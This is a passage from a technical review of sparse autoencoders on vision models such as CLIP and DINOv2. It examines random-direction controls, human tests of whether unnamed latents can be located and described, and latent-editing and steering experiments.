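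- **Nearly fixed directions.** Each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Fixed encoder.** The encoder rows stay random. The SAE can still learn the decoder and the threshold above which each latent is active.

In a simpler test than AIS, a language model labeled a latent using up to 15 of the text passages that activated it most strongly. The model then predicted which of 100 new passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Across 200 randomly chosen latents, the average accuracy was 0.90 for a trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for one with nearly fixed directions. With a fixed encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

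The table gives three other measures for BatchTopK, averaged over three runs. The second is how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a review's sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The third scores targeted edits, such as making the language model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language spoken in Paris.

| | Fully trained | Nearly fixed directions | Fixed directions | Fixed encoder |
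|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match trained SAEs, and that current measures therefore can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Across two models and several layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at predicting concepts in 21 of 30 and at targeted edits in 20 of 30. Training clearly helps, but less than one would expect if these measures depended on finding the right directions.

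The version with nearly fixed directions, which comes closest to the trained SAE, is also the least random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If d is the random starting direction and f is a real feature at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

$$0.8\,d + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has length 1 and stays within the limit, and its similarity to f is 0.6. Colin and colleagues counted directions from two runs as the same if their similarity was above 0.5, so they would have called this a match. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of a given feature, but a partial match like this one doesn't require the start to be that close. They also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, where the similarity to f can reach only about 0.31, accuracy on concepts fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from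 0.73 to 0.68. Partial matches therefore probably don't explain most of the performance.

Another objection is that the label test never uses a latent's direction. It checks only when the latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder is trained in two of the three controls. A latent can therefore respond to a sensible concept even if its direction is arbitrary. This makes the control with a fixed encoder the fairest one for label scores, and it scores lowest of the three.

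SAEs might also represent concepts through groups of latents, in which case testing single latents would miss what training adds. When the researchers predicted concepts from the best five latents, the trained SAEs scored about 3 to 7 percentage points higher than the best frozen version, depending on the model, layer and SAE type. They see this as evidence against the objection, although five latents may be too few for concepts spread over many.

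### How a random direction earns a good label

A random encoder row can produce a nameable latent because the activations aren't random. Suppose photos of dogs have the activation (4, 0) and photos of cars have (0, 4). The row (0.87, 0.5), which points 30 degrees away from the dog axis, gives dogs a value of 3.5 and cars a value of 2. With a threshold of 3, the latent is active on every dog and no car. The label "dog" predicts its activity perfectly, although the row was not trained to detect dogs. Any row closer to the dog axis than to the car axis would give the same result with a suitable threshold.

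The same can happen with thousands of kinds of image. A random row gives some kinds higher values than others, and a high threshold keeps only the highest. The latent is easy to name if those kinds are related, but has no visible theme if they are, for example, kittens, tractors and staircases. This fits the result for the fixed encoder, where some latents had good labels and most didn't.

A large dictionary adds to the effect. If only one random latent in 1,000 matched a concept well, a dictionary of 73,728 latents would still contain about 74 that did, and a score that uses the best latent for each concept would be based on those matches.

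A good label is therefore evidence about when a latent is active, but only weak evidence that the vision model represents the concept as a separate direction. The share of latents with acceptable labels is more informative when compared with the share for a control SAE with a fixed encoder. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found acceptable labels for about 65 percent of the latents in one layer of Gemma 3's vision encoder. This result would be much stronger evidence of an effect of training if 20 percent of the control's latents passed the same cutoffs than if 60 percent did.

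### The frozen test on vision models

For vision models, Korznikov and colleagues only compared trained SAEs with fully untrained ones and did not run the frozen test. They used four layers of CLIP and the trained SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had released. They chose latents active less than 0.1 percent of the time and looked at images from four levels of activation. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged this by eye, without scores, so the comparison doesn't measure how large the difference is.

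Li froze an SAE's directions on vision models, and no pair of latents passed the removal test. Because that test depends on the directions, it separates trained SAEs from those with frozen directions far more sharply than the label scores do. However, it gives no information about names.

The L1 SAEs of Chiaburu and colleagues may be an accidental version of the frozen test. On all three image collections, the largest overlap between two of their directions is 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for the other two vision models. Identical values would be very unlikely if training had moved the directions differently each time. The values are also close to the largest overlap expected among 12,288 random directions, about 0.29 in 384 dimensions and 0.21 in 768. Either training left the directions almost where they started, or the researchers computed the overlap from the starting values by mistake.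 If training barely moved the directions, then SAEs with essentially random directions and trained encoders reached a mean AIS of up to 0.35, higher than any of the TopK SAEs.

Comparing a direction with its random starting value could also help explain why it has no name. Korznikov and colleagues found that most directions in one language-model SAE were still close to their starting values after 5 percent of training. By then, the SAE already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end. If unnamed directions in a vision SAE have moved much less than named ones, many are probably left over from the random start. If they have moved as far, training has shaped them, and their lack of a label needs another explanation.

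## What people can locate and describe

People should be able to recognise an unnamed concept in new images but struggle to describe it, so researchers need to test recognition and description separately. Scores such as AIS can't do this because they start from a written label.

### Learning from examples and learning from words

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) introduces two tests that differ only in what a person learns from. The researchers studied clusters of images, not SAE latents, from two networks trained without labels. One network, SeLa, sorts images into 3,000 clusters as part of its training. For the other, MoCo, the researchers grouped the activations into 3,000 clusters after training.

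In the first test, a person sees ten images from a cluster and two new images, and picks the new image that belongs to the cluster. In the second, a short description replaces the ten images. The share of correct answers is the cluster's learnability in the first test and its describability in the second:

$$\text{learnability} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{ten images}), \qquad \text{describability} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{description})$$

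Guessing gives 50 percent in both.

Some clusters nearly match one ImageNet class, and others mix many. Laina and colleagues measure this by purity, which is 1 − H/log 1000, where H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster. Purity is 1 if all images share a label and 0.67 if they are spread evenly over ten. In groups of clusters with a purity above 0.4, people were right 94 to 100 percent of the time with examples and 94 to 99 percent with descriptions written by a person. Results with examples and descriptions differed clearly only for purities between 0.3 and 0.4, equivalent to an even spread over roughly 60 to 130 classes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for these clusters, with ordinary ImageNet classes for comparison.

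| | Ten images | Description by a person | Description by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa clusters | 71.8 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| MoCo clusters | 89.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet classes | 99.0 | 95.6 (class name) | – |

People learned the MoCo clusters much better from images than from a description, as one would expect of concepts without words. But the program's descriptions worked better than the human ones, so about half of the gap came from poor descriptions rather than a limit of language. The remaining gap is six points. ImageNet classes, which all have names, have a gap of more than three points, so a small gap is weak evidence of missing words.

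Words worked better than images for the SeLa clusters. Laina and colleagues give the example of a cluster that the phrase "low quality photo" describes well. Someone who sees ten blurry photos of different things may look for a common object and miss the blur. A category that people fail to learn from examples may therefore still be meaningful, and may even have a short name.

These scores also depend on how different the two new images are. When the wrong image came from the most similar other cluster, accuracy fell to between 55 and 75 percent, even for clusters that nearly matched one class. This is partly because 3,000 clusters divide ImageNet's 1,000 classes into small pieces. SeLa has separate clusters for portraits and full-body views of snow leopards, and for indoor and beach volleyball. People can see these differences, and the program's descriptions mention them, but for many neighbouring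 clusters people couldn't tell which image belonged where.

### Choosing between two images

Research on single neurons used a similar test in which people chose between two images. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) argues that it is more practical to test what people can do with a category than to ask them to define it, because nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories.

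Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest study of this kind, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it strongly. They were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, and newer, larger networks did no better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

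The new images in this test were the ones in ImageNet with the most extreme activations for each unit. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which still activate the unit far more strongly than most images do. Accuracy dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the first test weren't reliably easy in the harder ones. People had apparently learned what a unit's strongest images look like, but not what the unit responds to in general.

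Colin and colleagues also found that people can pass this test by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two new images also shows corn, the other one must be right, whatever the unit responds to. To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network (2,480 trials), and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (1,840 trials). Both results are significantly above chance.

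This control also affects comparisons between networks. In the original study, people scored 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, with scores about 27 points above baseline for ViT-B/32 and 23 for ResNet-50.

Another way to correct for a baseline, besides subtraction, is to assume that a participant understands the unit in a share u of trials and answers those correctly, and relies on elimination or guessing in the rest. The accuracy is then u + (1 − u)b, where b is the baseline. Solving for u gives 57.5 percent for ResNet-50 and 56.9 percent for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The control shows that raw scores from this test aren't comparable, but not that the transformer is easier to understand.

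Laina and colleagues' test is less open to this shortcut because it shows no counterexamples to eliminate. But it tests clusters rather than directions, and it can't show whether people know which part of an image matters.

### Clicking on the pattern

Colin and colleagues gave people two tasks instead of a choice between images: clicking where a latent is active in a new image, and describing the latent in words. They tested latents from six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which the researchers call foundation models. After quality checks, the analysis included about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

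For each model, they trained a TopK SAE on the final layer's patch tokens, with 38 active latents per patch. The dictionaries had 3,840 latents for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others. To choose which latents to test, they selected the three that mattered most for classifying each of 559 ImageNet images, excluding latents that were active on more than 10 percent of patches. They used the same images for every model. Because one latent can matter for several images, this gave between 545 and 1,305 different latents per model.

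Participants learned about a latent from nine images that activate it strongly, a heatmap for each image, and a synthetic image optimised to activate the latent. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that repeatedly covers random parts of an image and records how the latent's activation changes. In the first task, participants then clicked on a new image, and Colin and colleagues compared the click with that image's RISE heatmap.

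A raw heatmap value would be hard to compare across latents, since some heatmaps have one small peak and others are almost uniform. The score therefore uses ranks. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

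A click scores 1 on a pixel with the highest value, 0.5 on one with the mean value, and 0 on one with the lowest value. If a heatmap has a small peak, so that 80 percent of pixels lie below the mean, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75. If only 50 percent of pixels lie below the mean, a click at the same percentile scores 0.9.

A random click's average score depends on the heatmap, although the first version of Colin and colleagues' paper, from May 2026, states that it is always 0.5. Random clicks on pixels below the mean average 0.25 and those above it average 0.75, so the overall average is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, where p_μ is the share of pixels below the mean. This equals 0.5 only if half of the pixels lie below the mean. For the heatmap with the small peak, it is 0.35. The revised version defines chance as the score at the mean value. On this scale, random clicks score lower on concentrated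 heatmaps than on even ones, which puts models with concentrated latents at a disadvantage.

A more serious concern is that someone who knows nothing about a latent may click on the main object rather than at random, and the main object is often the right place for a latent that matters for classification. Some of each model's score may therefore come from good guesses about where to look. Colin and colleagues could measure this by replacing the nine images with uninformative ones, as they did for the older test, but they don't report doing so for the clicks.

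RISE also highlights the regions that influence a latent, which aren't always the regions where it is active. For DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits, the heatmap would probably highlight the rabbit, and participants would click there and write "rabbit". The latent would score well on both tasks, even though no participant had noticed that it is active around the rabbit and not on it.

### Scoring what people write

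In the second task, participants saw the same three kinds of evidence, wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This part covered about 300 latents per model, chosen evenly across the range of click scores. Colin and colleagues score the descriptions in two ways:

- **Plausibility** measures whether a description fits the images. A program cuts a small square around the heatmap's peak in each of the nine images, and CLIP compares the squares with the description. The score is the average cosine similarity. In practice it runs from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of other latents average 0.19.
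- **Agreement** measures whether different people write similar things. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the descriptions of one latent.

The small squares help distinguish an object from its parts. With them, the description "stingray's bulging eyes" scores higher than "stingray" for a latent that responds to the eyes.

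Neither score measures whether a description predicts the latent's activity. If a latent responds to the branch but several people name the bird, their descriptions will score well on agreement and perhaps on plausibility. The opposite error matters more for unnamed directions. A description such as "sharp detail on the left, blur on the right" may be correct and still score low, because CLIP learned from captions, which rarely contain such phrases.

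Colin and colleagues partly checked whether the results depend on the scorer by rescoring the descriptions with six other vision-language encoders. The two models that had learned from labels scored highest with all six, so their lead doesn't depend on using CLIP as the scorer. The order of the other models did change. CLIP's latents score well below DINOv2's with BLIP, one of the six, but above them with the original scorer. But all of these encoders learned from images and text, so they may miss the same things.

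### Results for six models

The table gives the median for each measure, with click scores multiplied by 100. The second column compares the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, HSIC.

| Model | Click score, RISE | Click score, HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
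| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B scores higher than the four foundation models on both tasks. All five are of similar size, and Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than comparable models trained on labels. This result is solid for descriptions but less so for clicks, where using HSIC heatmaps shrinks ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4 and drops ViT-S below both CLIP and DINOv3. SigLIP and DINOv2 score lowest with either heatmap method.

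The choice of latents may also favour the models trained on labels. These models learned to sort images into named categories, and the study tests the latents that matter most for sorting ImageNet photos into classes, so more of the latents tested in these models may match something with a name. A study that chose latents for their role in depth estimation might find a smaller gap, or a different order.

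People were more confident about DINOv2's latents than about any other model's, yet they located them least accurately and agreed about them least. High confidence in a label is therefore poor evidence that the label is right. DINOv2's border latents could produce this pattern because they are easy to mistake for latents for ears or towers, but Colin and colleagues didn't check which latents caused the overconfidence.

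The study covers only part of what an SAE learns. In every model except ViT-S, the tested latents make up 7 to 17 percent of the dictionary, and the least important latents, which may include many of the obscure ones, had almost no chance of being selected. The rule excluding very active latents removed only about 7 to 90 candidates per model. The study also used only one SAE setting per model, so a different dictionary size or K could change the scores. Differences in seed stability, however, don't explain the ranking.

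### What goes with a higher score

Of the properties Colin and colleagues compared across the six models, locality correlates most strongly with the models' scores. Locality is how concentrated a latent's heatmap is in a small part of the image. They measure it with the Hoyer index, which is 0 for a uniform heatmap and 1 if a single pixel has all the activity. Its rank correlation is 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. When a heatmap is diffuse, people have nothing definite to look at and must guess what the highlighted regions have in common.

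The second property is agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. This agreement correlates with the three scores at 0.84 to 0.85 on THINGS, one collection of such judgements. On another collection, Levels, the correlations are 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, has no clear relation to any of the scores.

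With just six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level in an exact test without ties. Only the correlations of locality with clicks and with plausibility are that high. Colin and colleagues also tried more than 20 combinations of properties and scores, which makes a chance finding more likely. They acknowledge that with so few models they can't separate properties that occur together.

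The small sample also weakens their claim that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model classifies or segments images. They base this claim on the lack of any significant correlation, but the correlation between segmentation and plausibility is −0.77, which would be strong evidence of a trade-off with 30 models. With only six, the data are about as consistent with a trade-off as with no relation.

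Zimmermann and colleagues had already compared individual units within models and found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did on it. The two results can both be true. Zimmermann's team studied neurons, which are often polysemantic, and a neuron can be active in one small spot for several unrelated reasons. Alternatively, locality may only correlate with some other difference between the six models. Colin and colleagues have scores for thousands of latents, so comparing local and diffuse latents within one model would help decide between these explanations, but they report only the averages per model.

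### The "superhuman" conjecture

Colin and colleagues suggest that one reason foundation models score lower may be that they have learned "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but which people can't readily understand. Such features are perhaps partly why these models match or exceed people on many benchmarks. Some unnamed directions would then be real concepts that people can't recognize, rather than ones they only lack words for.

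This is a conjecture that the study doesn't test. A low score could equally come from a mixture, a fragment of a larger structure or an artifact of the SAE. The results also give the conjecture little support. If superhuman features made models more capable, more capable models should be harder to interpret, but Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated. DINOv3 is one of the most capable models in the study, and people located its latents about as well as CLIP's. Even for DINOv2, the median click score is 71, which suggests that people could roughly locate a typical latent among those tested.

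A convincing example would be a latent that people can't recognise even after seeing many images and related latents, that reappears in other training runs, and that improves the model's predictions. Colin and colleagues measured importance and seed stability but didn't combine them to look for individual latents like this.

### Latents that people could locate but not describe

The best candidates for concepts without words are latents with high click scores and poor descriptions. In an appendix, Colin and colleagues show examples of all four combinations of good and bad scores on the two tasks, including latents that people located well but described badly. They don't say how many of these they found.

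In the main results, click scores and plausibility have a correlation of 0.84. This correlation compares the medians of six models, so it doesn't show whether latents that people can locate but not describe well are rare within a model. About 75 of a model's 300 latents would be above the median for clicks and below the median for descriptions if the two scores were unrelated within that model, and none would be if both scores ranked the latents identically. The published figures are consistent with any number in between.

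It would also be hard to classify individual latents with these data. In a pilot study of 80 neurons, Colin and colleagues found that testing more neurons made a model's average more reliable than testing each neuron more often. They therefore tested many latents and collected only one to three clicks per latent on average. This works well for ranking models, but one lucky click can make a latent look easy to locate.

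Human annotation provides more evidence that such latents exist. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers inspected about 6,600 latents from all layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labels. They report that some latents are difficult to describe concisely even though their top images or patches show a clear pattern. Their "semantic" category includes consistent concepts that no single word describes well, and "miscellaneous" covers patches with a clear visual similarity that fits no other category. A separate category, "uninterpretable", is for latents where the annotators saw nothing in common.

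Sixteen people without special training also rated latents and neurons as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. They rated latents higher than neurons in every layer, but rated latents in the middle layers lower than those in the early and late layers. According to the researchers, the middle layers often represent things that take effort to see, such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. Both can be described in a few words, so a latent can be hard to recognise even if it is easy to describe. The ratings measure only whether people believed they saw a pattern, and DINOv2's confidence scores show that this belief can be misleading.

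The same study includes a latent that is easy to describe but hard to locate. It responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits within one of the model's patches. People can't see the patch grid, so someone who has learned "L-shaped corner" will click on corners that don't activate the latent. For latents that respond to a property of the whole photo, such as motion blur, the click task may have no single right place to click. Choosing between two photos, as in Laina and colleagues' test, suits these latents better.

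A better test would combine the two designs. One group would learn a latent from its images and then click on new ones. A second group would see only a description and click on the same new images. Colin and colleagues say that they can't test descriptions directly because the vision models have no reliable way to judge whether a text matches a latent. The second group's clicks would provide that test without CLIP having to score the text. If the second group does as well as the first, the description is good enough, even if its plausibility score is low. If it does much worse, the images contain something that the description leaves out. It would make sense to try several descriptions before concluding that no words would work, because a simple program closed about half of the gap that a human description had left for the MoCo clusters.

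## Whether the model uses an unnamed direction, and whether people can learn from it

People can learn to locate some latents that they describe poorly, but a latent that people recognise may have no effect on the vision model's output. Researchers test for an effect by changing the latent and comparing the outputs.

### Changing one latent

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, set out the procedure in six steps:

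1. Encode the activation x into a code z, and decode z into the reconstruction x̂.
2. Compute the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change one entry of the code, for instance by setting it to zero.
4. Decode the changed code.
5. Add e back, which gives the edited activation x′.
6. Run the rest of the model on both x and x′, and compare the outputs.

Everything else cancels, so x′ differs from x only by a multiple of the latent's direction, as in the edits that Gu and colleagues used to redraw images. The procedure is the same whether or not the latent has a name.

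Without step 5, the comparison mixes the latent's effect with the effect of everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which can be large. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the final CLS token of CLIP-B/32 with an SAE's reconstruction, without changing any latents. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photos, fell from 56.6 to 36.3 percent. A researcher who removed one latent and skipped step 5 could wrongly attribute a drop of about 20 points to that latent.

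Adding the error back can also hide part of a latent's effect. Suppose an activation contains "blue" at strength 5, but the latent captures only 4.5 because an L1 penalty shrinks its value. The other 0.5 is in the error, so it stays in x′ after the latent is set to zero. Other latents may carry the same information, so finding no effect when one latent is removed doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the direction.

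A large effect shows that the output depends on the direction, but not that the direction has a single meaning. Take the "yellow and striped" direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has an activation of 5 on the yellow, striped fish. Removing it lowers the stripes readout by 3 and the yellow readout by 4. Someone who measured only the yellow readout would see a strong, consistent effect and might label the direction "yellow". A long enough vector in almost any direction will also change the output, so researchers should compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

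### Edits in CLIP and DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 11 of CLIP-B/16, together with a linear classifier for bird species. They selected the wing in a photo of a blue jay and found a latent for blue feathers. When they reduced that latent, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

For DINOv2, they trained a readout that assigns each patch to an ADE20K region class. They then suppressed a "sand" latent in every patch of a photo. The readout now labelled the sandy patches "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the other patches hardly changed.

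Both results are what we would expect if the labels are right. But Stevens and colleagues found the latents by hand in an interactive tool and present mostly single images, so it's unclear how often an edit works this cleanly. The readout also limits what an edit can reveal. A bird classifier can only output a species, so removing an unnamed latent would appear as a shift from one species to another. That shift might be a useful clue to what the latent represents, but it wouldn't describe it.

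Stevens and colleagues also compared CLIP and DINOv2 by the images that activate their latents. One CLIP latent is active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another is active on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. One DINOv2 latent is active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activate it most strongly show lamps. The closest DINOv2 match for the crash latent is not active on some of the crash examples. They conclude that training with language leads CLIP to learn abstract concepts that DINOv2 doesn't.

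The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that CLIP has a dedicated latent for some of these concepts. DINOv2 could represent "crash" with several latents, and Stevens and colleagues did find DINOv2 latents for visual details such as crumpled metal. They also started from CLIP latents with familiar names and looked for counterparts in DINOv2. Starting from DINOv2 instead might reveal latents that CLIP lacks, and these could well be harder to name.

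### How many CLIP latents steer the output towards a word

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured the effect of thousands of latents. They set one latent at a time to a fixed, very high value on all patches. Before and after each change, they compared CLIP's image vector with 5,000 words to give each word a probability. A latent's steerability is the sum of the squared changes in these probabilities, averaged over images. If steering spreads all the probability equally over n words that had almost none before, the score is about 1/n.

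Joseph and colleagues call a latent steerable if it scores above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words. In an SAE on layer 11 of CLIP-B/32, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents (11 percent) passed. About 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". The steerable share was typically 10 to 15 percent in the deeper layers and was similar for CLIP's own neurons. However, the SAE has 64 times as many latents as the layer has neurons. In samples of a quarter of each, the latents gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons to about 50.

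The model may still use some of the other 89 percent of latents. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may have no meaningful effect on the output, while others may work only in combination or represent things that the 5,000 words don't cover. As an example of the last case, they show a latent whose most strongly promoted words include "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", but also "rings" and "mouse". They consider the latent coherent and believe that its concept isn't in the vocabulary. It could also be a mixture of concepts, since "mouse" has no obvious connection to sand.

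The score can also be misleadingly high or low. A latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5, even though the words are unrelated. A latent that promotes 20 words for parts of a helicopter has a clear theme but would score about 0.05 and fail. The score measures how well a few words capture a latent's effect, so it will tend to reject the latents that lack a word.

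The high value used for steering may also push activations far from anything CLIP normally computes. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering ordinary SAE latents in UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP vectors, tended to produce noisy images.

### Using latents that nobody has named

Removing latents avoids extreme values, and researchers can choose which ones to remove without naming them. Joseph and colleagues did this to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which writing a word such as "tiger" on a photo of something else makes CLIP classify it as a tiger. They selected the latents that were more active, on average, in images with such writing than in images without it. They then added latents with similar directions to the selection, for a total of 495 out of 49,152.

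Removing these latents raised accuracy on three collections of attacked images from 66 to 72 percent, from 63 to 67 percent and from 54 to 79 percent. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell by 0.7 points. The group has an obvious description, "writing in the image", but removing the 495 latents did not require knowing what each one stands for.

In a second test, Joseph and colleagues used CLIP to classify photos of celebrities as male or female. CLIP does worst on one combination of gender and hair colour, so they removed latents that were more active on blond people. In the best case, accuracy for the worst group rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent, while removing random latents left it at 77.8. All the percentages reported for this group are multiples of 1/180, so it probably contains 180 photos, and the gain would be six more photos classified correctly. When they allowed accuracy in the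 other groups to fall by up to four points, accuracy for the worst group reached 86.7 percent, which would be 16 more photos than at the start.

Chatzoudis and colleagues use all the active latents without choosing among them. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), trains a TopK SAE on CLIP's CLS tokens and needs no class labels. To classify a new image, it multiplies every active latent by a factor γ and decodes the result. It then subtracts the ordinary reconstruction, scales the difference by λ, and adds it to the original activation. Finally, it rescales the result to the original activation's length. The table shows accuracy in percent.

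| | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 61.1 | 51.8 | 56.6 |
| CLIP-B/32 with VS2 | 64.5 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 64.0 | 55.1 | 61.1 |
| CLIP-B/16 with VS2 | 68.1 | 56.1 | 62.9 |

At first sight, this is direct evidence that unnamed latents can be useful. But Chatzoudis and colleagues also prove that, before the length is restored, the steered activation equals

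$$x + \alpha\,(x - b) + \alpha\,(\hat{x} - x), \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$$

Here b is the SAE's baseline, which is close to the average activation. The middle term moves the image away from that average, which emphasises what makes the image distinctive. The last term is the SAE's reconstruction error. If it is zero, the result doesn't depend on the individual directions. With b = (1, 1), x = (3, 2) and α = 0.5, the result is (4, 2.5) for every dictionary that reconstructs x perfectly, even one with meaningless directions.

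The gains therefore can't show that any particular latent is useful. The main comparison lacks a simple control, which would be to move each image away from the average without an SAE. When the SAE fits badly, the error term lowers accuracy. An SAE trained on the three collections in the table lowered accuracy on aircraft photos from 24.9 to 18.6 percent, while one trained on aircraft photos raised it to 27.7 percent.

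The choice of latents does matter in a follow-up test. For each image, Chatzoudis and colleagues found 50 similar training images and steered along the difference between the average code of those in the image's class and the average code of the others. When they used the true classes, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with CLIP-B/16 rose from 64.0 to 85.4 percent. Most of that gain comes from the similar images and their labels, since the same method reached 84.1 percent with CLIP's own vectors in place of the codes. When they used classes guessed by CLIP, the SAE version beat the version using CLIP's vectors on the bird photos in CUB (57.0 against 54.0 percent), but the two were almost equal on CIFAR-100 (79.1 against 79.0 percent).

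In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) also use latents without naming them. When they fine-tune CLIP on a new task, they penalise any latent that becomes active on an image where it was inactive before, to preserve what CLIP already represents. They note that a plain penalty on all changes to the activations, without an SAE, already recovers most of the robustness that fine-tuning usually destroys.

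### How much accuracy rests on directions without labels

None of the vision studies above estimates how much of a model's accuracy depends on unlabelled directions. To measure this, a researcher could try to label every latent by a stated procedure, remove those the procedure fails to label, keep the reconstruction error, and measure accuracy again. Removing random groups of latents with the same total activity would be a control.

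Even then, the answer might not be a single percentage, because named and unnamed latents can carry the same information. In an experiment by Ro and colleagues on CLIP, one model's ImageNet accuracy rose slightly whether they removed the whole-image latents, which seem harder to name, or the local ones, so neither removal shows how much accuracy depends on that group. A fair estimate would have to report the effect of removing the named and unnamed latents separately and together.

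### The case for discovery

SAEs may be good at revealing what a model has learned even if they are an imperfect tool for controlling it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, though their evidence comes mainly from language models.

When researchers know in advance which concept they want, simpler methods often work better than SAEs. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Kantamneni and colleagues with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE codes did no better than classifiers trained on the model's activations. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning were both more effective than steering with an SAE at making a language model talk about a chosen concept. In vision, Klotz and colleagues found that supervised probes detected the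 attributes of birds better than latents did.

The results on detection arise because an SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks. But a classifier needs examples of a concept, and people can't collect examples of a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE gives researchers a list of candidate concepts to search. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on text, picked the latents that predicted how many people clicked on a headline, and labelled them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using topic models.

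Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable latent can still be useful for discovery. Once a latent has led researchers to a concept, they can label the concept in the data themselves and no longer need the latent. If the latent is inactive on half of the relevant headlines, they'll notice during labeling. In detection or steering, the same gaps directly cause errors.

They acknowledge that some researchers may consider work on known concepts more important, and that SAEs have had some success there too. A bigger difficulty for unnamed directions is that the checking stage needs a description so that someone knows what to mark. If a concept has no words, people who have learned it from example images would have to do the marking, and researchers would first have to show that they can.

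### Known traits in butterfly wings

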